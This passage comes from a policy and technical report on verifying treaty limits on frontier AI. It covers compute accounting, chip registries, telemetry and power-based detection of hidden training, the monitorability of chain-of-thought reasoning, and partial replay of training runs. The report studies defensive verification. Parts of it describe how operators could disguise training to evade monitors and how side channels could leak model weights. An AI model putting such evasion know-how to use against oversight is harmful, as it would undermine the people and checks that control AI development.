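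If those fractions carried over to the site with 10,000 H100s, a verifier with only power readings could miss 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP or more in the quarter. Even the best case leaves about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained, more than four times the ceiling. At that rate, the site would use up a margin of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. The A100 is an older chip and a treaty would use several instruments together, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that a small error at a very large site can amount to a large training run.

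Checking a compute limit by re-running the declared work requires the model's weights. To repeat a stretch of training, a machine needs the code, the data and a checkpoint of the model from the start of that stretch. The weights serve as evidence of how the chips were used. The limit is still a number of FLOP, and the procedure doesn't test what the model can do. So inspectors can verify a ceiling on compute without access to the model only where there are too few chips to break it, or where other evidence accounts for the chips' use closely enough. At a large site, separating the declared run from an undeclared one probably requires sealed machines, the fourth degree on the scale.

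Treaty drafters could avoid some of this by changing the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that if a rule covers only the development of models, inspectors need not check every claim about other uses, and it could be enough to know how much compute went into development. Inspectors could leave much of a data center out of that calculation if its chips were locked into groups too small to train a large model. MIRI suggests chips that can only run models. Under either approach, developers would accept less flexible equipment in return for less inspection, and some might well prefer that.

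### A ban on models above a test score

Suppose the treaty bans any model that answers more than 60% of the questions correctly on an agreed test of dangerous biological knowledge. Even if inspectors knew every chip the developer owns and how many FLOPs it used, they would not know the model's score, because learning the score requires testing the model.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on research, observes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to a model will affect what it can do. An inspector who had the weights would still have to test the model. She could learn very little about its knowledge of biology by reading a trillion numbers, so she would have to run it and ask it questions, which she could also do through an interface without having the weights.

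Queries are therefore the lowest level of access that can expose a violation. If a model scores 70% through the developer's own interface, inspectors need no deeper access to establish that it broke the rule. A score of 41% is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Scher, also the lead author of the MIRI draft, states that testing cannot currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. The demand for fine-tuning and other deeper access comes from this limitation.

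How much this matters depends on the wording of the clause. If a treaty banned models that score above 60% on a named test, given in a named way, a sealed machine could run the test and determine compliance exactly. If it banned models that are able to help make a pathogen, a score would only be evidence about that ability. The first wording would be much easier to verify, but the public presumably cares more about what models can do.

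Even the narrow wording needs to fix the length of the test as well as the score, or some honest developers would be accused of violations. A model whose true accuracy on such questions is 55% complies with the rule, but on a test of 200 questions it would still score above 60% by luck about one time in fourteen. With 2,000 questions, that would almost never happen.

A state could also hide a model from inspectors. A capability ceiling applies to every model a state has, including those it never sells, so testing is of little use unless inspectors know which models exist. They would learn that partly from the accounts of compute described above. Verifying a ban on dangerous models therefore requires both the access needed to test them and much of the monitoring needed for a compute ceiling.

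### Limits on training code and data

For rules about how developers make a model, the important secret is the training code. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives five rules that the United States and China might agree on. One, an annual or twice-yearly summit, needs no inspectors. The other four would require that models' reasoning stay monitorable, that developers report every model and checkpoint by handing over hashes, that every model be approved before use, even inside a company, and that nobody use models for listed purposes such as fraud.

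Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor who reads these steps may notice a model planning something it should not. But developers might build models that instead reason in internal numbers that no person can read, known informally as neuralese. Cankaya's rule would have frontier AI developers avoid such designs. He counts reasoning as monitorable if the model cannot do its tasks without the written steps, if the steps accurately reflect its goals and actions, and if human supervisors can follow them almost as they appear.

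A reviewer can find out whether a model passes text or unreadable numbers from one step to the next by reading the code that trains and runs it, without access to the weights, because this is a matter of design. Whether the written steps accurately reflect what the model is doing depends on the trained model, so reading the code can't settle it. Someone has to run the model and see, for example, whether it can do the same tasks without the steps. A treaty that only prohibited the unreadable design would be easier to verify than one that required accurate written steps, but it would also provide less assurance.

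Scher describes two ways code might be reviewed. In the first, developers would submit all the code for training on monitored clusters, and an automated reviewer would check that it used only methods that were already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. In the second, an AI system would screen a company's production and research code and report only findings that bear on compliance, such as that some code implements a novel training algorithm. Inspectors would not see the code itself, but a rival could learn from even one such finding that there is something worth looking for. Weights are safer in this respect because a sentence can't contain a usable part of a weight file.

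Small experiments are a bigger gap. Scher cites work by Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Reviewing code on the large monitored clusters would still stop developers from using a forbidden method there, which is where they would want to use it.

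Rules about data need another step to verify. Scher gives the example of a rule meant to keep models from becoming good at AI research. No more than 5% of the training data could be computer code, and the finished model would have to score below a threshold on tests of that skill. A machine can count the code in a dataset, but it must also establish that the developer trained the model on that dataset and no other. The methods for doing so still need research. Checking the score requires running the model, which requires its weights.

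All of these reviews work only if the developer hands over the code and data it used. Inspectors would have to check that by repeating some of the training, so they may need checkpoints even for rules that do not mention weights.

### How fast a compute ceiling slips

Verifying most rules about models eventually involves the weights, so there is an obvious case for limiting only compute. States would cap the size of training runs and accept whatever models resulted. This approach exposes the least secret information to inspectors, and it works to the extent that compute predicts capability.

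Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study estimating that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates from three to sixty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 a year, but it describes its method as quite unreliable.

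If the ceiling stays at 10^24 FLOP while efficiency improves, it will allow more capable models over time. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years' time will achieve what takes 9 times as much compute today, or 36 times as much if efficiency improves sixfold each year. To hold capability constant, the treaty would have to divide the ceiling by the same number. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need to reach the lowered ceiling.

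| Yearly gain in efficiency | A run of 10^24 FLOP in two years matches, today, a run of | Ceiling that would hold capability steady | Time for 16 H100s to reach that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 10× | 10^26 | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |

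The largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, a legal run in two years would come close to matching the largest of today's. The more commonly cited rates are slower but would still weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues put the open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times their ceiling. Developers who stayed within the ceiling could match that model after about eighteen months if efficiency tripled each year, or after about eleven months if it rose sixfold.

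The drift may be smaller than this, because the estimate of sixty is the highest that Barnett collected and ten times the upper figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but its own experiments suggest that the gain at a very small scale, around 10^16 FLOP, might have been only 20-fold. Some improvements help only in large runs, so a ceiling that kept runs small would deny developers part of the benefit. A steady yearly rate is also a simplification, since the same paper attributes 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the transformer. The drift could therefore be slight for several years and then happen all at once.

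A ceiling on training compute would still slow AI development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, total growth is fifteenfold. A ceiling that held would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency, and a government may want a ceiling for that delay.

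The usual remedy for drift is to lower the ceiling regularly, but the table shows that at sixfold gains an unmonitored cluster could reach the lowered ceiling within three weeks. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips, the task that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become impossible first. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card, and governing AI through compute would probably no longer work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work which found that thresholds low enough to catch risky small models would also disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. It concludes that limits on training compute will need continual adjustment and, eventually, tests of capabilities or outputs as well.

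Baker and colleagues doubt that any rule can hold back a capability permanently, as chips become more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that people can understand new capabilities and use them for defense before they spread. A compute ceiling could serve that purpose for a time, even as it became less effective, but someone has to test the models to understand new capabilities.

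Limiting only compute also works best if no dangerous model exists yet. Barnett's reasons are that training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, and that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to enforce the last two limits in the table, on approved models and forbidden uses, which usually requires evidence about the model or its outputs.

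### Coarse rules and the test ban of 1963

Cankaya objects to compute-only limits even while they last. He expects that checking totals, such as the FLOP of a training run or the division of chips between training and inference, will not be enough against covert development or use. A company could break his rules on reasoning, reporting, approval and forbidden uses without any total looking wrong. For example, it could keep every run under the ceiling and still use an unapproved model to defraud people.

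He would therefore collect evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips do. Devices on the data center's network would record traffic and give the verifier only hashes of it. The verifier could later pick pieces of work at random, and machines in a sealed environment would re-run them and check them against the lists of approved models and banned uses. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is an approved model put to a banned use, and a system that could detect that could also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run. The design is very ambitious, and he asks readers whether it attempts too much.

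Defenders of compute limits can reply that states may never accept so much monitoring, and that a coarse rule they sign is better than a precise one they refuse. Cankaya himself expects that which rules get negotiated will depend largely on what can be verified. The best-known precedent is the nuclear test ban. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides did not agree on the number or settle their other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

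A compute-only treaty would follow the same pattern, limiting large, visible activity and leaving out what inspectors could check only by getting close to the secrets. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks verifying training compute is defensible in the near term. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and inspectors can detect it before the model is finished. Under the agreement he imagines, large runs would serve as a warning. States would have to declare them and let others monitor them, but could then continue. He does not think compute can permanently stand in for capability, partly because models can gain new abilities by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run.

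The 1963 treaty ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere, but both continued to develop weapons through underground tests, which the treaty allowed, for more than a quarter of a century. Companies under a compute ceiling would have a similar reason to work on efficiency and on longer reasoning at the time of use. Ending the atmospheric tests also ended most of the radioactive fallout, whereas models trained within a compute ceiling could still become dangerous as training methods improved.

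AI limits also differ from nuclear test bans in timing. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and trying out methods later used in the verification system of the comprehensive test ban, which opened for signature in 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though he warns that AI cannot wait as long. The ban on atmospheric tests meant the same thing in 1983 as in 1963, but at a threefold gain each year, a fixed compute ceiling would be 9 times looser after two years and about 59,000 times looser after ten.

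## What chip accounting, telemetry and data-center monitoring can show

To enforce a limit on compute, inspectors have to know where the chips are and roughly what they have been used for. Factory records, site visits, power meters, network traffic and data-center staff can all help, and none requires access to a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are, from deployable today to speculative. Billing records and rough power monitoring are available now. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are among the least developed.

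### Registering chips from the factory

A registry would record each AI chip when it is made and each time it changes hands. In Koopmanschap and Barten's version, officials track every new chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data center, and they presume that any other transfer is forbidden. This is feasible because few companies are involved. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and on ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If officials could not track a factory's output, states could halt its production.

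The registry would be much weaker for chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to miss, but the same chips spread over a few hundred buildings might not attract attention. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings.

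Sales documents can fill some of the gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses checks that the United States could put in place within about a year to find out whether exported chips stay where they should. Nvidia sells through a handful of big distributors, which in turn sell through many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low for effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. They think such checks would catch only cheaters of low to moderate sophistication. A state cheating on a treaty would presumably evade these checks more easily than a smuggler, since its own customs officers write some of the documents.

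### Counting chips on site and checking their location

At a declared site, inspectors compare the serial numbers on the chips with a list, and they can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a site declares 50,000 chips and 1% are missing, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, the sample has to be about 2,900 for the same chance.

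Chip accounting only works if the list of chips is accurate. The records of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, show what companies have shipped over the years, which may differ from what is in a data center today. Inspectors also have to be sure that they are counting working chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly in part by showing inspectors non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that the equipment runs and to check its labels for tampering. They still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive and intrusive, so they would reserve it for high-risk cases.

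They give the same high rating to two methods that nobody yet uses to verify export controls. In one, an authority picks chips at random and asks the owner to return them at short notice, which an owner who has secretly resold them can't do. In the other, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of Frankfurt.

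A slow reply proves little, since ordinary congestion also causes delay. The method also provides no information on chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it locates the key, not the chip itself, so it depends on the key staying in the chip. But it is cheap, runs continuously, and reveals nothing about the chip's work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it as a first filter and sending people when something looks wrong. Rival states could probably agree to it more easily than to most of the other checks here, although it would cover only chips already on the register.

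### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites may miss data centers below about 10 megawatts mainly because of how operators cool them. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which normally stand on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

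The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten say it rests on a single open analysis, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but outsiders can't know by how much.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A utility can easily spot a steady 10-megawatt load, but between 335 and 1,325 known data centers worldwide draw at least that much. So do smelters, paper mills and some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has counted. The records would therefore give inspectors a list of places to look at. Inspectors would also need cooperation from the utility, which in many countries answers to the government under suspicion.

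All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. How much such a site matters depends on the treaty's limit.

### Adding up the compute

To see how precise compute accounting can be, suppose a site has 50,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. In 90 days they could perform at most 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so if average utilization is 40%, the site did about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the operator's declared training runs and customer traffic add up to 95% of that, the unexplained 5% is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

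A gap like this is the difference between 40% and 38% utilization, and an honest operator could easily misjudge its own figure by that much. The gap could also hide a training run. Whether it matters depends on the treaty's ceiling on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and the four that give numbers set ceilings that differ by a factor of 1,000. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor them from 10^22, one proposal would ban runs above 10^25, and two would ban them above 10^27.

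| Ceiling on a training run (FLOP) | As a share of the site's work in the quarter | Time for a steady 5% gap to add up to it | Hidden H100s that could reach it in a year at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.006% | 3 hours | 1 |
| 10^24 | 0.6% | 12 days | 32 |
| 10^25 | 6% | 4 months | 320 |
| 10^27 | 640% | 32 years | 32,000 |

A 5% margin is more than enough for a ceiling of 10^27. Even an operator who could combine the unexplained compute from 20 such sites would need more than a year and a half to reach it. For a ceiling of 10^25, the margin is just enough for one quarter, and inspectors would have to carry the unexplained compute forward because the total would pass the ceiling after about four months. For 10^24, they would need to account for more than 99% of what the site did, and for 10^22 accounting is not feasible. The last column shows that a hidden site capable of breaking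 the ceiling is also easier to find when the ceiling is higher. Satellites have a fair chance of finding a site with 32,000 H100s, the minimum for breaking the loosest ceiling within a year, but almost no chance of finding one with 32.

The gap somewhat overstates the danger, because spare capacity scattered over 50,000 chips is not equivalent to a training run, which needs many chips working together for weeks. But 5% is an optimistic margin for inspectors who rely on power meters, since Kimpson and colleagues found that power records limit hidden compute only weakly when the operator tries to deceive. Inspectors would also need to agree on how to count operations, since an H100 does about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

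Meters inside the chips would narrow the margin. H100s already count operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and the operator's software can access them. One proposed design builds thousands of small security blocks into each chip, which use up a licensed allowance as the chip computes. At under 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If firms began now, the treaty could rely on these features in the early 2030s.

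### Telling training from inference

Accounting measures how much a site computed. Telemetry can also show what kind of work it was, because training and inference make chips behave differently. Unlike inference, training includes a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, and a step that updates them. When many chips train together, they also stop at regular intervals to exchange results. Until recently, researchers had mostly tested whether they could recognize these patterns when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. In four sets of experiments in 2026, researchers also tried to disguise training as permitted work.

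Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, taught a classifier to recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with false alarms on about 3% of the other work. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on kinds of disguise it had not seen, or 92.2% when the test included disguises built with knowledge of how it worked. It caught only 43% to 87% of the hardest of these. It did better when training used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of disguised runs, which is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of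 chips.

All of this depends on readings reported by the chip's own software, and an operator who controls that software could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware prevents such forgery. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals of chip activity that a verifier could use without trusting the chip or its host computer.

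The verifier could also own the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

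A foreign verifier's sensitive probe could leak information about a model without ever touching it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's architecture, its weights and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier did nearly as well at a sampling rate 256 times lower, so a treaty could probably specify a slower probe. Nobody has yet shown how slow it would have to be to protect the weights.

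Classifiers like these look for training, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checked whether a chip's current matches the work its operator declared. The verifier first records permitted work on the operator's own chip, then flags anything that doesn't resemble it, so it doesn't need to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

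The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor usually sounds the alarm constantly and the verifier notices. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Running known training as a test exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model, and he did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat this monitor. One false alarm is very weak evidence of the false alarm rate, but if the rate it implies held for 50,000 chips, inspectors would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that raise them together.

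Putting a probe on every chip would be intrusive, so it matters whether a single meter for a whole building could detect training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which power rises while the chips compute and falls while they communicate, about once a second. They tested their method on a simulated data center. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm often evaded detection. Its strongest version concealed training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the method still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result, so an operator who used it would also have to hide almost twice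 as much compute from chip accounting.

I trust the ordering of those results more than the percentages, because the simulated inference in particular relies on assumptions that nobody has checked against measured traces.

The method detects cycles in power use, but bulk inference jobs and the chips' own power controls can produce cycles similar to those of training. Power-smoothing equipment, which operators may install to protect the grid, weakens the signal unless the verifier puts a meter closer to the chips. If a site is allowed to do some training, the meter can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one or measure the size of either. This kind of evidence is therefore much better for verifying a rule that a data center may only do inference than for verifying a limit on FLOP.

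Nobody has shown that such systems survive a determined attack in a working data center. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to find out, using two servers with 16 H100s in total. It will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model is loaded. One target is to estimate compute from power with an error of at most 10%. At the 50,000-chip site, a 10% error would be twice the gap in the example. Other targets are to detect any unauthorized move of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level. The announcement gives no test results. Lucid Computing says that the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody has solved the step from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system can't detect undeclared chips.

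### Slowing the links between chips

A treaty could also make large training runs impractical on certain chips, so that inspectors would have less to detect. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on how much data can pass between groups of chips (bandwidth) or how quickly it arrives (latency).

The idea relies on training needing far more traffic than serving customers. If a model has a trillion weights and the chips training it have to exchange one byte per weight after each step, they exchange 8 × 10^12 bits per step. A link of 100 gigabits a second would need 80 seconds to carry that, and a link of 1 gigabit a second more than two hours, whereas a normal step takes about a second. An answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text, so the slower link could still carry tens of thousands of answers every second. If each group of chips is big enough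 to run a model and has only a slow link to the outside, the site can serve customers but can't easily train a frontier model.

Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and perhaps a meter on the link, without reading the traffic. This is one of the more attractive checks because it relies on equipment that inspectors can see. Honest operators would give up some flexibility, and the check only works as long as training needs fast links.

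### Training in many places, and training that is mostly inference

That last condition is getting weaker, because researchers have been developing ways to train with much less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten count this among the trends that will make any compute threshold harder to enforce. When a developer spreads one run over many sites that exchange results only occasionally, each site's meter measures a small part of the load, the traffic between sites is modest, and no single cloud provider sees the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers. The simulated power meter was designed for chips that work in step, and its designers didn't test it on training organized differently. Accounting is less affected, since FLOP can be added up across sites, but only if the states have declared all the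 sites.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. If it took 90% of the compute (an invented figure, since the share varies), a perfect classifier would correctly classify 90% of the compute as inference, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would show up as only 10^24 FLOP of training. A separate site that does only inference could also write the attempts. It would send out only text, so a slow link would hardly hinder the training.

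The treaty would have to say whether inference done to support training counts towards the ceiling. If it does, inspectors need to know what the outputs were for. Better sensors won't solve this, because even accurate power and network readings don't contain that information.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work at a site often know what the outputs were for. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or other human sources. An engineer can tell an inspector that a "customer service" cluster was in fact writing training data, which a meter could not detect.

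A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. Real employees do not decide independently, and in some countries they or their families would face serious reprisals, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of size. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about hidden sites, noting that smaller ones employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Whistleblowers and satellites are therefore both least useful for finding small sites.

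Unlike meters, interviews can reveal purpose but can't establish that nothing happened, since the operator may choose and prepare the people inspectors meet. They are probably most useful for pointing inspectors to a particular building or week, which inspectors can then check against the power records and the accounts.

### How the time to respond shrinks

Evidence of cheating is only useful if it arrives while the other side can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled how much time that leaves. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause work on more capable AI. Both freeze their existing programs but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because the model assumes that 81% of its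 early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as it catches up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would have more chips and would need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other finds out too late. If the other finds out in time, both race and get 1.0. A breakout stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. To provide that chance within a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce a finding at an average rate of 0.032 a month. The required rate rises to 0.044 for a window of 8.6 months and 0.067 for 5.7 months. Monitoring costs money, and in this example neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, because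 it would rather race. The required rate passes that limit after 18.9 months, and from then on the agreement can't hold voluntarily.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and a verified promise to do the same safety research extends it to 25.5 months. If the cost doubles, the agreement never works. A five-year pause, such as the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, would last longer than any of these periods.

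The dates deserve little weight because Gan assumed the payoffs and describes the calibration as illustrative. The model also treats the follower's overtaking as decisive in itself, although in the same simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first once it starts again. But whatever the exact payoffs, if chips keep accumulating during a pause, a country that breaks out later will move faster. Deterrence is also a modest goal, since at 32% a breakout still succeeds about two times in three. A government that wanted a 90% chance of finding out within 12 months would need a rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

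Gan's window matters most for hidden sites. At known sites, the experimental monitors raised the alarm within seconds or, at building level, usually within a day, so a window of 5.7 months is as good as one of 12. Finding an undeclared site could take many months, and it gets harder as sites get smaller. Growth in compute shortens the window, so a cap on chip production should keep it from shrinking. Two of the eight proposals include such a cap, and a factory registry is the natural way to enforce it.

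### Which of the four checks this settles

The search for undeclared data centers relies almost entirely on these methods, since access to models would not help. They can probably find sites large enough to break a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within a year, unless a state goes to great lengths to hide one. They can't do this for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

What monitoring can show about undeclared work on known chips depends on the treaty's rule. Meters and slow links could support a ban on training at particular sites, although the building-level evidence so far comes from simulations and reinforcement learning makes it less clear what such a ban covers. Accounting could support a high ceiling on FLOP, but under a low ceiling inspectors would have to explain almost everything a large site did, which means examining samples of the work itself.

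These methods leave the other two checks mostly unresolved. Telemetry can expose a crude false declaration, such as a data center declared to be serving customers while it is training a model, or a declared run too large for the chips that supposedly performed it. It can't show that a particular model came from a particular run, or that the developer used the code and data it named. These methods can settle whether the declared work complies only when a rule concerns the number of chips, their location or the amount they compute. Power readings may not distinguish two runs of the same size on the same chips, even if only one produces a model that the treaty forbids.

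## Checking a declared training run with saved checkpoints and partial replay

Inspectors can tell two such runs apart by repeating some of the declared training and checking whether they get the same weights as the developer. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so under most proposals inspectors would repeat only a sample. Researchers call this partial replay, or partial re-execution.

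### The procedure

The method began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a developer to be able to show that it had done the work of training, for example after a theft. A thief has only the final weights, while the developer also has the intermediate ones and knows which data produced each change. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for treaties (Chinchilla was a language model of the time). With later additions, the procedure has six steps:

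1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which divides the run into stretches. It also keeps the code, the settings, and a record of which data the model read in which order.
2. As training proceeds, the developer commits to its record by giving the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data.
3. The verifier picks some stretches at random. It picks them only after it has the hashes, because a developer who knew the choice in advance would have to be honest only about those stretches.
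4. For each chosen stretch, the developer loads the opening checkpoint, the data and the code into a group of computers that both sides trust. The computers recalculate the hashes to confirm that these are the same files.
5. The computers train the model from the opening checkpoint to the end of the stretch, then measure how far their weights are from the developer's next checkpoint.
6. The verifier enters the declared runs, now tested, in its accounts of what the known chips did.

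The start of the run needs a separate test because a developer could begin from a partly trained model, instead of the usual random numbers, and leave that model's earlier training out of the record. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license data to developers, raises this concern about firms that train on private data before using the trust's data.

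Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the starting weights look like fresh draws from the distribution that the developer names. In their experiments with two image classifiers, one model's weights failed the test after an average of seven training updates and the other's after one, when both models were still little better than chance. A developer who says it started from an older model also has to supply that model's training record, and so on back to a random start.

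### How much of a run to repeat

If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and the verifier replays *n* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% false and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, the same as when inspectors look for missing chips. For a given *f*, the chance doesn't depend on the length of the run. The 300 samples repeat 3% of the original compute in a run of 10,000 stretches and 0.3% in a run of 100,000.

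Replaying even 3% of a run can take a lot of computing. A run on 50,000 chips for 90 days uses 4.5 million chip-days, and replaying 3% of it would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 such chips for 135 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow, is much easier to check, because 128 H100s at 40% of their top speed could replay 3% of it in about a week.

Shorter stretches save compute but require more checkpoints. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. To continue a run from a checkpoint, the computers usually need the optimizer's state as well. This is a set of running averages that the training program keeps in order to decide how far to shift each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two such numbers per weight, so a complete checkpoint takes up about 6 terabytes. (At four bytes per number, which is also common in training, all the storage figures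 below would double.)

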